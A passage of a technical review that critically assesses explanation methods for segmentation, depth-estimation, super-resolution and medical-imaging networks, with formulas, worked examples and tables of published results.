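The clearest biases were in a detector, YOLOv6, which used dog-related channels to detect frisbees. When Dreyer and colleagues painted out the dog in one photograph, the detector missed the frisbee. Switching off the dog channels lowered the frisbee logit by about 6 percent in images with a dog and had no significant effect in images without one. The detector also relied more on people to find surfboards than on surfboards to find people. This matches the training images, where 97 percent of surfboards appear with a person but only 5 percent of people appear with a surfboard.

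These checks are good evidence that L-CRP found something real, because they changed the image or the network and measured the output. The paper has less evidence for segmentation. In its main example, the network segmented a horse using a channel for vertical bars, which responded to a hurdle, but Dreyer and colleagues report no experiment in which they removed the hurdle. They also did not plant a bias, so L-CRP has not been put through the test that grid saliency passed.

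### The smallest sufficient region

Grid saliency never removes any of the object. *MiSuRe Is All You Need to Explain Your Image Segmentation* (Hasany, Mériaudeau and Petitjean, 2024) drops this restriction to find out how much of the object a network needs. MiSuRe (short for "minimally sufficient region") starts with everything black except the predicted object. It widens the visible area a few pixels at a time until the network's output has a Dice score above 0.9 with its original prediction. An optimization then prunes that area, penalizing the size and roughness of the mask and rewarding a high Dice score. MiSuRe therefore preserves the shape of the prediction, whereas grid saliency preserves the probability of the class.

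Hasany and colleagues compared MiSuRe with RISE and with Seg-Grad-CAM applied at the bottleneck. They used COCO photographs, abdominal CT scans and synthetic images of clothing items. In the synthetic images, a U-Net had to segment only the three items that formed a triangle. The table gives the Dice score between the original prediction and the prediction made from the highlighted region, followed by the size of that region relative to the object. The Seg-Grad-CAM and RISE results are for the lower of the two cut-offs tried, which keeps more of the image.

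| Images and network | Seg-Grad-CAM | RISE | MiSuRe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triangles, U-Net | 0.665 (27.4) | 0.995 (26.1) | 0.965 (0.63) |
| CT, U-Net | 0.431 (254) | 0.935 (319) | 0.797 (11.4) |
| CT, TransUNet | 0.102 (89) | 0.920 (300) | 0.775 (12.6) |
| COCO, DeepLabV3 | 0.693 (5.5) | 0.883 (9.2) | 0.810 (0.22) |

MiSuRe's regions are far smaller for a moderate loss in Dice score. This is hardly surprising, since its optimization works directly on the two quantities in the table. The poor results of Seg-Grad-CAM are more informative, especially on TransUNet, which contains a transformer. There, a region 89 times the size of the organ on average still failed to reproduce the segmentation. (Ratios this large are possible because many organs cover only a tiny part of a slice.)

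On COCO, MiSuRe kept an area only about a fifth the size of the object, often just a strip along its edge. Hasany and colleagues suggest that networks rely mainly on contours in photographs and on whole organs in CT scans, though they call for more experiments. The region's size depends heavily on the settings, so there is evidently no single smallest region. On COCO, raising the size penalty a hundredfold shrank the average ratio of kept area to object area from 0.33 to 0.06, while the Dice score fell only from 0.82 to 0.75.

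The triangle images come close to a planted-cause test, because each item belongs to the foreground only because of the other two. But MiSuRe starts with all three items visible, so it can produce its maps without recovering that relationship. A good test would be to explain one item at a time and check whether the other two appear in the map.

### What to put in place of the removed pixels

Segmentation networks are not trained on images like a cut-out rider on flat grey or a strip of train on black, so their responses to these images may be poor evidence of how they handle the originals. Optimizing the mask makes this problem worse, because it can produce odd patterns that happen to restore the prediction.

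Hoyer and colleagues used a coarse grid, which leaves little room for such patterns. In the synthetic experiments, they tried five shades of grey and used the one that harmed the prediction least. They also trimmed the edge of the target region, where border errors might dominate, and reset faint mask values to zero at every step. But the cut-out still shows the object's silhouette against a plain background, which is a strong clue, and choosing the most favourable grey strengthens that clue. An object may therefore need less context on grey than it did in the street, in which case grid saliency would underestimate context dependence.

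MiSuRe adopts the reset of faint values and adds a smoothness penalty, but it fills removed pixels with black and uses a mask of 224 by 224 cells. A mask this fine can trace an object's outline. If it keeps a thin band around a train, the band shows the train's shape whatever pixels it contains, and the network may be segmenting the train from that shape. The effect of mask size is consistent with this. On COCO, going from 56 to 224 cells per side cut the retained area from 1.97 to 0.22 times the object's area, yet the Dice score rose from 0.77 to 0.81. These results don't prove that the network uses the outline, because a finer mask can also remove useless pixels more precisely. Filling the kept band with a flat colour and running the network again would show how well it can segment from the outline alone.

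Filling the hole left by a removed object with a plausible background, as Shetty and colleagues did, gives more natural images but can restore the removed object. *Inpainting Insights* (2026), a study of classifiers, shows an inpainting network reconstructing rose hips from the few edge pixels left around the hole. Widening the hole fixed this. Shetty and colleagues had also widened their holes, by 7 pixels on ADE20k, and removed only objects that covered less than 30 percent of the image. They argued that poor inpainting would have affected all classes, whereas they found sharp effects on a few.

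*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAMS, a recent method related to MiSuRe that also optimizes a mask to preserve a chosen output. It fills removed areas with a blend of two altered copies of the same photograph, one heavily blurred and one warped and recoloured. At the initial setting, a fully removed pixel is three quarters blurred copy and one quarter distorted copy. Trędowicz and colleagues tested SEAMS on classifiers and general-purpose image encoders and found that the maps were compact and changed little between runs.

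The method accepts any differentiable output, so one could apply it to the logits of a segmentation mask. The blur would be a drawback for studying context, because a blurred road is still a grey band under a car. If that band is enough for the network, the explanation mask need not include the road.

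## Depth estimation and super-resolution, where there is no class to explain

Depth-estimation and super-resolution networks have no class logits to sum into a target scalar. A depth-estimation network outputs distances, and a super-resolution network outputs the colours of a larger, more detailed version of a small photograph. Unlike a higher logit, which means more support for a class, a greater distance isn't support for anything. Researchers therefore have to decide which aspect of the output to explain.

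Two simple target scalars show how much depends on this choice. One is the mean of the depth map. Suppose an edit to the photograph moves the left half of a room one metre nearer and the right half one metre farther away. The mean stays the same, so an explanation of the mean would miss the edit. The other is the difference between the new depth map and the original:

$$d(\tilde{x}) = \lVert f(\tilde{x}) - f(x) \rVert^2$$

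This registers both shifts, but its gradient at the original image $x$ is zero because $d$ has its minimum there, so input gradients and Grad-CAM would return an empty heatmap. Using this target requires changing the image.

### Selecting the pixels that preserve a depth map

Hu, Zhang and Okatani (2019), in *Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation*, chose the difference between depth maps. For a depth network $N$ and an image $I$ with $n$ pixels, they looked for the mask $M$ that keeps as few pixels as possible while preserving the output:

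$$\min_M \; l\big(N(I),\, N(I \odot M)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{n} \lVert M \rVert_1$$

The loss $l$ compares the distances, surface slopes and surface orientations in the two depth maps. Because of how they normalized the images, hidden pixels take on the photograph's average colour. The approach resembles the smallest-region methods for segmentation, but optimizing each mask directly gave noisy results, so they trained a second network, $G$, with 25.3 million parameters, to predict the mask from the photograph while $N$ stayed fixed. They also tried the reverse, searching for the pixels whose removal harms the depth estimate most, but got no useful maps.

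On indoor photographs from the NYU-v2 dataset, one of the depth networks had an average error of 0.555 metres with the whole image, 0.617 with 75 percent of the pixels, 0.758 with 36 percent and 0.882 with 22 percent. Hu, Zhang and Okatani used the 36 percent setting for their analysis and described its accuracy as similar to that for full images, although the error was more than a third higher.

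The masks kept some edges and dropped others, largely regardless of their strength. In one street scene from the KITTI driving dataset, the mask kept a guard rail but left out the white line on the road. Masks for street scenes nearly always included the area around the vanishing point. Keeping the pixels picked out by an ordinary edge detector instead gave less accurate depth, so $G$ had learned something more specific than edge detection.

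It is less clear that the masks show what $N$ uses, because $G$ receives the entire photograph and can pass on information through the shape of the mask, much as a thin band around a train reveals the train's outline. Masks for four depth networks also looked much alike. Hu, Zhang and Okatani took this as a sign that the method is stable, but it would also happen if $G$ mostly picked out features of the photograph, regardless of the network. Training $N$ with a different loss did change the masks, which is some evidence that they depend on $N$.

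For small objects, the masks often covered the interior as well as the boundary. Hu, Zhang and Okatani guessed that the networks recognize these objects and use their size to judge their distance. Researchers could test this guess with an experiment, but not with a heatmap.

### Moving and resizing cars

Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, ran such an experiment on four other depth networks, using KITTI photographs. A single photograph offers two main ways to work out the distance $Z$ of a car. If the camera's focal length is $f$ pixels, a car of height $H$ that appears $h$ pixels tall is at

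$$Z = \frac{f}{h} H$$

If the ground is flat and the camera is at height $Y$, the distance also follows from how far the car's base appears below the horizon:

$$Z = \frac{f}{y - y_h} Y$$

If a camera has a focal length of 700 pixels and is 1.5 metres above the ground, a car 1.5 metres tall appears 70 pixels tall at a distance of 15 metres, and its base is 70 pixels below the horizon. At 30 metres, both numbers are 35. Apparent size and position relative to the horizon give the same distance in ordinary photographs, so accuracy on a test set can't show which cue a network uses.

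Van Dijk and de Croon tested how four depth-estimation networks use an object's size and its position in the image by making the two cues disagree. They cut objects, mostly cars, out of KITTI photographs and pasted them into empty spots on other roads, at one to three times the original distance. In one version, both size and position changed with distance; in the others, only one of them did. The target scalar was the average estimated distance over a flat part of the car's front or rear. They took 1,862 measurements for MonoDepth, the network they studied most closely. The estimates of all four networks still roughly followed the intended distance when only position changed, but did not respond when only size changed.

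"How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?" concludes that the networks ignore apparent size. That is slightly too strong, because MonoDepth's estimates became more variable when size stopped changing with position. Also, a shrunken car with its wheels on the nearby road looks like a toy, and a network might use size more when size and position agree.

Relying on position makes the estimates sensitive to camera tilt. When the horizon in the photographs moved, the horizon in MonoDepth's depth maps moved only 0.60 times as far. The ratio was 0.71 in a second test, reported in an earlier preprint of the same study, which simulated tilt by cropping the photographs at different heights. All four networks underestimated the shift. If a network accounts for only 7 pixels of a 10-pixel shift, the formula above places a car 30 metres away at about 28 or 33 metres, depending on the direction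 of the tilt.

MonoDepth also needed a dark edge where an object met the ground. It missed a fridge and a dog pasted onto the road but detected both once they had a black shadow underneath. In tests on 60 backgrounds, a black bottom edge at least 13 pixels thick brought the estimated distance within 10 percent, on average, of the estimate for a realistic shape, but a white edge did not work.

These results show a limit of heatmaps that choosing a different target cannot remove. A car's size, position and shadow all lie in roughly the same pixels, so a heatmap over the car would look much the same whichever cue the network used.

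Later networks may use other cues. In *Towards Explainability in Monocular Depth Estimation* (2023), Arampatzakis, Pavlidis and colleagues tested networks on relative size in an experiment modelled on human vision studies. Average accuracy was about 77 percent, and some networks did much better. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) studied DINO, a general-purpose image encoder, by removing selected cues from photographs. It found depth features that respond to perspective lines, to shadows and soft lighting, and to abrupt changes in texture.

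### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Gradient methods can still explain a continuous output if someone supplies a target scalar $f$. Integrated gradients, one of the methods that missed the planted texture in the digit experiment, averages gradients along a path from a baseline image $x'$ to the real image $x$, so that it still works where the output has levelled off:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

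If a function of one pixel rises from 0 to 1 as the pixel goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, its gradient at $x = 2$ is zero. On the path from a baseline of 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5 and the attribution is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which equals the rise in the function. In general, the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, where $x'$ is the baseline, a property called completeness. Completeness holds for every baseline, so it can't show which one is right.

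*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) describes the baseline as an uninformative input, such as a black image, that the model scores near zero. A depth network has no such input, because it outputs some depth map even for a black image. If the mean depth is 3 metres for the black image and 2.5 metres for the photograph, the attributions explain the difference of −0.5 metres rather than the predicted depth of 2.5 metres.

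The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ also means that a black pixel always gets an attribution of zero when the baseline is black. The dark shadow under a car, which strongly affected MonoDepth's output, would therefore almost disappear from the heatmap.

### Local attribution maps for super-resolution

In *Interpreting Super-Resolution Networks with Local Attribution Maps*, Gu and Dong (2020) designed a target and a baseline for explaining networks that enlarge photographs. An output pixel's brightness mostly follows the input's brightness at the same place, so explaining it reveals little. They instead explained the presence of edges and texture in a small output patch. Their detector $D$ adds up how sharply the brightness changes from pixel to pixel inside the patch.

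Their baseline is a blurred copy of the photograph. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have the values 10 and 50. Halfway to black they are 5 and 25, so the edge is fainter but still there. Strong blurring turns both into about 30 and removes it. The path also differs from the standard one. Mixing a sharp image with a blurred one produces artefacts, so the method reduces the width $\sigma$ of the blur step by step:

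$$\gamma(\alpha) = \omega(\sigma - \alpha\sigma) \otimes I, \qquad \mathrm{LAM}_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial D(F(\gamma(\alpha)))}{\partial \gamma(\alpha)_i} \, \frac{\partial \gamma(\alpha)_i}{\partial \alpha} \, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the network, $\omega$ is the blur and $\otimes$ is convolution. The values again add up to the change in the target, $D(F(I)) - D(F(I'))$, where $I'$ is the blurred image. Gu and Dong found that 100 steps along the path were enough.

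They measured how widely a map spreads with a diffusion index, $\mathrm{DI} = (1 - G) \times 100$, where $G$ is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. If all the pixels in a four-pixel image contribute equally, the index is 100, and if one pixel contributes everything, it is 25. They compared 48 networks on 150 difficult images, explaining the central 16-by-16 patch of each image. Networks with more widely spread maps tended to reconstruct the images better, with a correlation above 0.8 between the logarithm of the index and reconstruction quality.

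Quality here includes the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which measures closeness to the true image in decibels. The table gives some of the results.

| Network | Diffusion index | PSNR (dB) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FSRCNN | 0.8 | 20.30 |
| CARN | 1.8 | 21.27 |
| EDSR | 3.0 | 20.96 |
| RRDBNet | 13.4 | 20.96 |
| RCAN | 16.6 | 22.20 |
| SAN | 18.6 | 22.55 |

RRDBNet's maps spread much more widely than EDSR's, yet the two networks reconstructed equally well. Thirty of the 48 networks were versions of FSRCNN or EDSR in different sizes, so larger networks may have both wider maps and better output without one causing the other. *Activating More Pixels in Image Super-Resolution Transformer* (2022) reports a later exception, SwinIR, a transformer that reconstructs better than RCAN although its maps are no wider.

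### Comparing the three choices

The depth and super-resolution studies each define their own target and reference point.

| Study | Number explained | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hu, Zhang and Okatani | Difference from the original depth map | Image with pixels in its average colour |
| Van Dijk and de Croon | Estimated distance of one object | The object at its original size and position |
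| Gu and Dong | Strength of edges in one patch | Blurred image |

Because the masks reflect only the size of the difference between whole depth maps, they can't show whether a guard rail made the road look longer or shorter, or which part of the depth map depended on it. Moving a car in the image shows both, but only for cues that someone thought to vary and only for pasted objects. Van Dijk and de Croon could therefore say little about how the networks judge the distance of a wall or a tree.

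The edge detector responds as strongly to a false stripe as to a real one. Gu and Dong noticed that SAN and another network, DRLN, used a wide area of one image and still produced the wrong texture. They also displayed absolute values, which don't show whether a pixel strengthened or weakened the edges. They didn't remove the highlighted pixels to see whether the patch changed. Neither they nor Hu, Zhang and Okatani repeated their analysis on a network with random weights.

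### Testing whether the highlighted pixels matter

Hu, Gu, Dong and colleagues later examined the effect of individual parts of the input in *Interpreting Low-level Vision Models with Causal Effect Maps* (2024). They replaced patches of 8 by 8 pixels with patches from other photographs and measured the PSNR of a chosen output region. They rejected black patches because these stand out from their surroundings and can disrupt the network, and blurred ones because blurring a smooth patch changes nothing. For each patch that affected the region, they averaged over 50 replacements.

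For RCAN, an average of 31 percent of patches improved the output, 21 percent made it worse and 48 percent had no effect. In one image, the most harmful patch worsened the result by 4.98 decibels for SAN and 3.43 for RCAN, but only 0.31 for SwinIR. Changing a single pixel in RCAN's most harmful patch improved the result by 5.13 decibels. A widely spread attribution map therefore doesn't mean that a network makes good use of the area.

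This test also has limitations. PSNR compares the output with the true image, so the map shows what affects the network's accuracy rather than what affects its output. If replacing a patch changes one wrong texture in the output to an equally wrong one, the test records no effect. Replacing one patch at a time also underestimates the importance of repeated patterns. If a building has twenty identical windows, replacing one may not matter even if the network relies on them together.

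Fischer, Ødegård and colleagues studied two recent transformer networks, Depth Anything V1 and V2, in *Explaining Monocular Depth Estimation*. They blacked out parts of underwater photographs and recorded the effect on separate regions of the depth map. Heatmaps for a single region resembled those for the whole depth map, with an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.93, where 1 means identical. When they counted only evidence that increased a region's estimated distance, the similarity fell to between 0.47 and 0.69. A heatmap for the whole output is therefore a poor substitute for one that explains a particular region. But black patches add edges that could themselves affect the depth estimates, since for MonoDepth a dark edge was enough to suggest an obstacle.

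Cirillo, Schiavella and colleagues (2025), in *Shedding Light on Depth*, measured faithfulness directly. They explained the mean depth of two networks, the small METER and the larger PixelFormer, with input gradients, integrated gradients from a black baseline, and attention rollout, which combines a transformer's attention weights across layers. On 654 NYU images, they altered the 1, 5 or 10 percent of pixels that each method ranked highest, and separately the same share of those it ranked lowest. If the resulting errors in the depth map are $r$ and $i$, their score is

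$$\mathrm{AF} = \frac{r - i}{r + i}$$

A score near 1 means the top-ranked pixels matter far more, and 0 means the ranking is useless. The scores below are averaged over the three shares.

| Network and alteration | Input gradient | Integrated gradients | Attention rollout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METER, black | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| METER, noise | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| PixelFormer, black | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
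| PixelFormer, noise | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.05 |

Cirillo and colleagues recommend input gradients for METER and integrated gradients for PixelFormer, but in their table the best method appears to depend more on the test than on the network. On both networks, integrated gradients did best when the test blacked pixels out, and input gradients did best when it added noise. Integrated gradients from a black baseline favour bright pixels, and blacking out a bright pixel changes the image more than blacking out a dark one. A map of brightness alone might therefore score above zero, and the study did not include one as a control. With a third alteration, an adversarial attack, all the averages lay between −0.01 and 0.08.

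The measures also disagreed. In one setting, integrated gradients scored 0.93 on an established correlation-based measure, but altering the top-ranked pixels harmed the depth predictions more than altering the bottom-ranked ones in only 43 percent of images. In addition, the heatmaps explain the mean depth, while the test measures errors across every pixel.

Explanations in words have done no better. Ali, Rayyan and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Proven*, built a system that labels the likely cause of each error in a depth map, such as an object's boundary or a reflection, and applied it to eight networks. On 300 regions where one of them, Depth Anything V2 Small, had failed, the labels agreed with the consensus of five human raters no better than chance. They also edited images to remove the supposed cause, and only one of four such tests supported its label. The reflection label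 looked convincing on NYU, where it matched annotations of mirrors and windows with a score of 0.83 (0.5 is chance), but its score fell to 0.39 on synthetic images. The label relied mainly on gaps in the depth sensor's readings, which synthetic images don't have.

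## Explaining single lesions in multiple sclerosis scans

In multiple sclerosis, the immune system damages the brain and spinal cord, leaving lesions scattered through the brain's white matter. A single MRI scan may show forty of them, and a heatmap for the whole lesion class gives little help to a clinician who doubts one. In *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation*, Federico Spagnolo's group in Basel changed two explanation methods built for classifiers, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM++, so that each map explains one lesion.

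The networks take FLAIR and MPRAGE MRI images as input. Lesions are bright on FLAIR images, and some are dark on MPRAGE images. The networks output a lesion probability for every voxel (a 3D pixel). The group kept the voxels above 0.3 and treated each connected cluster as one lesion, which became the target region $M$.

### SmoothGrad for one lesion

The calculation starts by adding slight random noise to the scan. For each output voxel $u$ in the lesion, it then finds the gradient of that voxel's logit $y_u$ with respect to every input voxel $v$. For noisy copy $n$ of the scan, this is

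$$D^n_u(v) = \frac{\partial y_u(x_n)}{\partial x_n(v)}$$

A lesion of 100 voxels therefore produces 100 maps for each noisy copy of the input. The simplest way to combine them is to average over the lesion's voxels and the $N = 50$ copies, which is ordinary SmoothGrad with the lesion's mean logit as the target scalar.

Averaging makes large lesions look faint, because each logit depends mostly on nearby input voxels. Suppose an input voxel has a gradient of 2 for the four closest output voxels and 0 for the rest. In a lesion of four voxels the average is 2, but in a lesion of 100 voxels it is 0.08. The group therefore kept only the gradient with the largest magnitude, along with its sign:

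$$H(v) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} D^n_{u^*}(v), \qquad u^* = \arg\max_{u \in M} |D^n_u(v)|$$

Both lesions now get the value 2. The rule keeps −2 from the gradients 0.5, −2 and 1. The group did not take absolute values or rescale each map to a common range, so readers can compare the values between lesions.

However, the new map no longer explains a single target scalar, because each of its values may refer to a different output voxel. Suppose that brightening one input voxel raises one logit in the lesion by 2 and lowers three others by 1 each. The lesion's summed logit falls by 1, but the map shows +2. Lesion size also still has some influence, because adding output voxels to a maximum can raise its magnitude but never lower it. The new map is also slower to calculate, since an average needs one backward pass for each of the 50 noisy copies, while calculating the maximum directly for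 a 100-voxel lesion needs 5,000.

### Grad-CAM++ for one lesion

Grad-CAM++ replaces Grad-CAM's plain average of the gradients with a weighted sum. The group made two changes to it. They limited the target scalar to the logits of one lesion, $s = \sum_{u \in M} y_u$, and they dropped the sum over positions, the step that costs Seg-Grad-CAM its information about location. Each channel $k$ then has a separate weight at every position:

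$$\omega^k(v) = \alpha^k(v)\, \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^k(v)}\Big), \qquad L(v) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \omega^k(v)\, A^k(v)\Big)$$

This version loses the sign because the first ReLU discards every negative gradient. It can also lose most of the magnitude. The coefficient $\alpha$ depends on second and third derivatives, which are zero for the logits of a network made only of convolutions, pooling and ReLUs. The original Grad-CAM++ avoids that problem by explaining the exponential of the score $s$. If $g$ is the gradient of $s$ at one position and $T$ is the channel's total activation, the coefficient becomes $1/(2 + gT)$, and the weight is proportional to $g/(2 + gT)$. With $T = 100$, increasing the gradient from 1 to 10 raises this value only from 0.0098 to 0.00998. The group made its quantitative comparisons with SmoothGrad only.

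Both methods gave values near zero for other lesions nearby, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The group wrote its Grad-CAM++ formulas for feature maps from the last layer. If only the final 1-by-1 convolution follows these feature maps, a Grad-CAM++ map with elementwise weights must be zero outside the lesion being explained, regardless of which parts of the image the network used.

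### The Basel networks and their saliency values

The study used 4,023 scans from 687 patients, each with a FLAIR and an MPRAGE image. (The 2024 preprint's abstract gives 4,043, but the training, validation and test scans add up to 4,023.) Four clinicians had corrected lesion outlines drawn by an earlier network. The researchers compared a 3D U-Net with nnU-Net, which configures itself for a dataset, and Swin UNETR, which has a transformer encoder. They tested on 101 scans from 37 patients who were not in the training data. Normalized Dice corrects the Dice score for the total amount of lesion tissue.

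| | U-Net | nnU-Net | Swin UNETR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dice | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Normalized Dice | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| True positives | 3,050 | 3,112 | 3,516 |
| False positives | 1,818 | 1,954 | 2,018 |
| Missed lesions | 789 | 880 | 598 |

A predicted lesion counted as a true positive if it overlapped an annotated one at all. The saliency statistics all come from the U-Net, the least accurate of the three networks by Dice score. The supplement has example maps for the other two.

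On FLAIR, the maps were positive inside a lesion and negative around it, so making the lesion brighter or its surroundings darker would raise the lesion's logits. On MPRAGE, the signs were reversed. The typical positive value on FLAIR was 0.50, and the typical negative value on MPRAGE was −0.20. The group concluded that the network relies more on FLAIR, as doctors do for most white matter lesions. One would expect these signs from a network that has learned how lesions look. But a gradient measures sensitivity, and an input's contribution also depends on how much the lesion stands out in it. Blanking one image type and running the network again would measure reliance more directly.

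The group then compared the highest and lowest FLAIR values of each map. They used ten spheres per scan, each the size of an average lesion, as examples of tissue without a lesion. The table gives medians.

| Volume explained | Highest value | Lowest value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True positive | 2.00 | −0.64 |
| False positive | 1.63 | −0.52 |
| Missed lesion | 1.20 | −0.36 |
| No lesion | 0.47 | −0.25 |

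All pairs of lesion groups differed significantly (p < 0.001). However, many patients had several scans, so the same lesion could enter the test more than once, and a test that treats every lesion as independent overstates the certainty. The researchers also did not match the groups for lesion size. If false positives and missed lesions tend to be smaller than correctly found ones, part of the difference may come from the maximum in the formula.

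### Moving a lesion and removing its surroundings

In one of the study's "sanity checks", the researchers explained the network's output for a patch of healthy white matter and got values about a fifth as large as for true positives. In another, they explained the output for the single voxel at a lesion's centre, and the map concentrated around that voxel. These checks show that the map depends on the image and the chosen region, but not that it depends on what the network learned, because even in an untrained convolutional network an output voxel responds mainly to nearby input. The opposite signs on FLAIR and MPRAGE would probably disappear if the network's weights were randomized, but the published study does not report such a test.

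The group also moved a clearly visible lesion in scans of ten patients. The U-Net detected it at a new place in the white matter but not outside the skull, even when 3 millimetres of surrounding tissue moved with it.

This led to a larger experiment on how much surrounding tissue the networks need. The group took correctly found lesions of roughly average size (191 lesions for the U-Net, 173 for nnU-Net and 161 for Swin UNETR) and set everything outside each lesion to zero. They then restored the surroundings one millimetre at a time, up to 35 millimetres. The U-Net and nnU-Net needed 7 millimetres to detect all their lesions again, and their scores stopped rising at 12 to 15 millimetres. Swin UNETR needed 13 millimetres, and its scores levelled off after 15.

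This is direct evidence of context dependence, because the group changed the input and measured the output. As with other cut-outs, though, the artificial edge may have suppressed detection. The group suspects that Swin UNETR was more sensitive to the procedure because it divides its input into tiles 8 millimetres wide. They also suggest that training patches of 96 millimetres per side may be larger than necessary, although they did not train with smaller ones.

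The experiment does not test the saliency maps. Saliency did not fall to zero until about 44 millimetres from the lesion, far beyond the distance at which the scores stopped rising. The 44-millimetre figure may partly reflect the patch size, since a patch extends only 48 millimetres from its centre. A simple test of the maps would be to restore voxels in order of saliency and, separately, in order of distance from the lesion. If restoring by saliency recovered the detection no faster than restoring by distance, the maps would tell us little more than that nearby tissue matters.

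### Filtering false positives with saliency maps

In *Exploiting XAI maps to improve MS lesion segmentation and detection in MRI*, Spagnolo, Molchanova and colleagues (2024) also used the maps to find the U-Net's errors. They computed 93 radiomic features from each FLAIR saliency map. These are statistics of intensity and texture that researchers normally take from the scan itself. The group trained a logistic regression on the features of 11,569 true positives and 9,434 false positives from the training scans, then used it to discard likely false positives in the test scans.

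| | U-Net alone | With saliency filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True positives | 3,050 | 2,732 |
| False positives | 1,818 | 763 |
| Missed lesions | 789 | 1,107 |
| Share of detections that are correct | 0.627 | 0.782 |
| F1 score | 0.701 | 0.745 |

The filter removed 58 percent of the false positives and 10 percent of the correctly found lesions. F1 weights false positives and missed lesions equally, but a clinic that worries more about missed lesions might not want the filter. Using only the highest and lowest saliency values did not improve F1, and neither did adjusting the U-Net's detection threshold. The detailed features therefore contained information about errors that a simple threshold could not extract.

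This is evidence that the maps correlate with errors, not that they are faithful. Many of the U-Net's false positives lie in the folds of the brain's surface. A map showing only each voxel's distance from those folds could filter out these false positives well without explaining anything about the network. Conversely, if the network marked true and false lesions for the same reasons, faithful maps of the two would look alike and be useless as a filter.

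Spagnolo and colleagues did not compare their filter with one trained on the same 93 features computed from the FLAIR image, or from saliency maps of a network with random weights. If either worked as well, the improvement would not come from the learned saliency. They also standardized the maps before computing the features. If they did this for each map separately, they removed the differences in magnitude that the signed maximum was meant to preserve.

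Giugliano and Sannino (2026), in *Regularization via gradient attribution for multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation*, used attribution maps in training instead. They penalized a network when a missed lesion had low attribution or a false positive had high attribution. This improved Dice scores for three network designs on two public datasets, reaching 0.706 and 0.747 with nnU-Net. Better accuracy doesn't validate the maps here either. Since the penalty rewards heatmaps that cover lesions, a heatmap that does so after training is weak evidence of how the network finds them. In the crack-tip experiment by Talies and colleagues, rewarding heatmaps for highlighting a useless corner of the image did not harm segmentation.

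### Shapley values for regions of a CT scan

A doctor may also want to know how the output would change without a whole organ or patch of tissue, which a gradient can't show. Shapley values, which come from game theory, measure this by removing regions in many combinations. Let $v(S)$ be a score for the output when only the regions in the set $S$ are visible, out of $K$ regions in total. The value of region $j$ is its average contribution over every order in which the regions could appear:

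$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(K - |S| - 1)!}{K!} \big[ v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S) \big]$$

Suppose a lesion alone scores 0.2, its surroundings alone score 0, and both together score 0.9. The lesion adds 0.2 if it appears first and 0.9 if it appears second, so its value is the average, 0.55. The surroundings add 0 if they appear first and 0.7 if they appear second, so their value is 0.35. The two values add up to the full score of 0.9.

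With $K$ regions there are $2^K$ combinations, so a method called KernelSHAP runs the network on a sample of them and estimates the values with a weighted linear regression. In *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, Brioso, Sichili and colleagues (2026) applied KernelSHAP to an nnU-Net that outlines lymph nodes and the spleen for radiotherapy planning. They trained the network on 32 whole-body CT scans and explained its output on 8 others. To remove a region, they gave all its voxels the CT value of air.

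They compared dividing the scan into about nine whole organs, into regular blocks that ignore anatomy, and into hybrid blocks cut along organ boundaries. They also tried four output scores that compare the network's new prediction with its original one inside a user-selected area. The Dice score measures the overlap between the two predictions. The true-positive score averages the logits of voxels marked in both predictions, and soft Dice also subtracts the logits of newly marked voxels. The false-positive score counts only the newly marked voxels.

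Here, "false positive" means a voxel that the network marks only after part of the scan is removed, not a mistake by an expert's standard. The false-positive score is therefore zero on the intact scan, no matter how many mistakes the prediction contains. To find out why the network wrongly marked a lymph node, a user could instead select that mark and explain its true-positive score.

Each combination requires a new prediction for the affected part of the scan. nnU-Net processes a scan in overlapping patches, so Brioso and colleagues stored the original result for each patch and reused it when no voxel in the patch had changed. This saved 15 to 32 percent of the patch computations. An explanation still took about an hour for whole organs (1,000 combinations) and two to two and a half hours for blocks (2,000 combinations). Sampling seems unnecessary for whole organs, because nine regions have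 only 512 combinations, and running them all would give exact values in about half the time.

To test faithfulness, they removed regions from most to least important and then in the reverse order. The table gives the average gap between the two score curves after rescaling, and a larger gap is better.

| Output score | Whole organs | Regular blocks | Hybrid blocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True positive | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
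| False positive | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Dice | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Soft Dice | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

Regular blocks do best on three scores, but Brioso and colleagues warn that these blocks can contain the target itself. Removing such a block deletes the lymph node, so the prediction disappears. This effect is strong in the unscaled results, where removing the highest-ranked regions first lowered Dice by an average of 0.99 over the whole process for regular blocks, compared with 0.20 for organs. With regular blocks, the prediction must have vanished almost at once. It is correct but not very useful to explain that the network needs to see the lymph node to outline it.

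The test also removes regions in the same way, and measures the same scores, as the method that produced the explanations, so it cannot detect errors caused by filling regions with air. It used eight scans and no competing method, so the results provide little evidence about whether KernelSHAP is more faithful than a gradient method.

### Aggregated attributions

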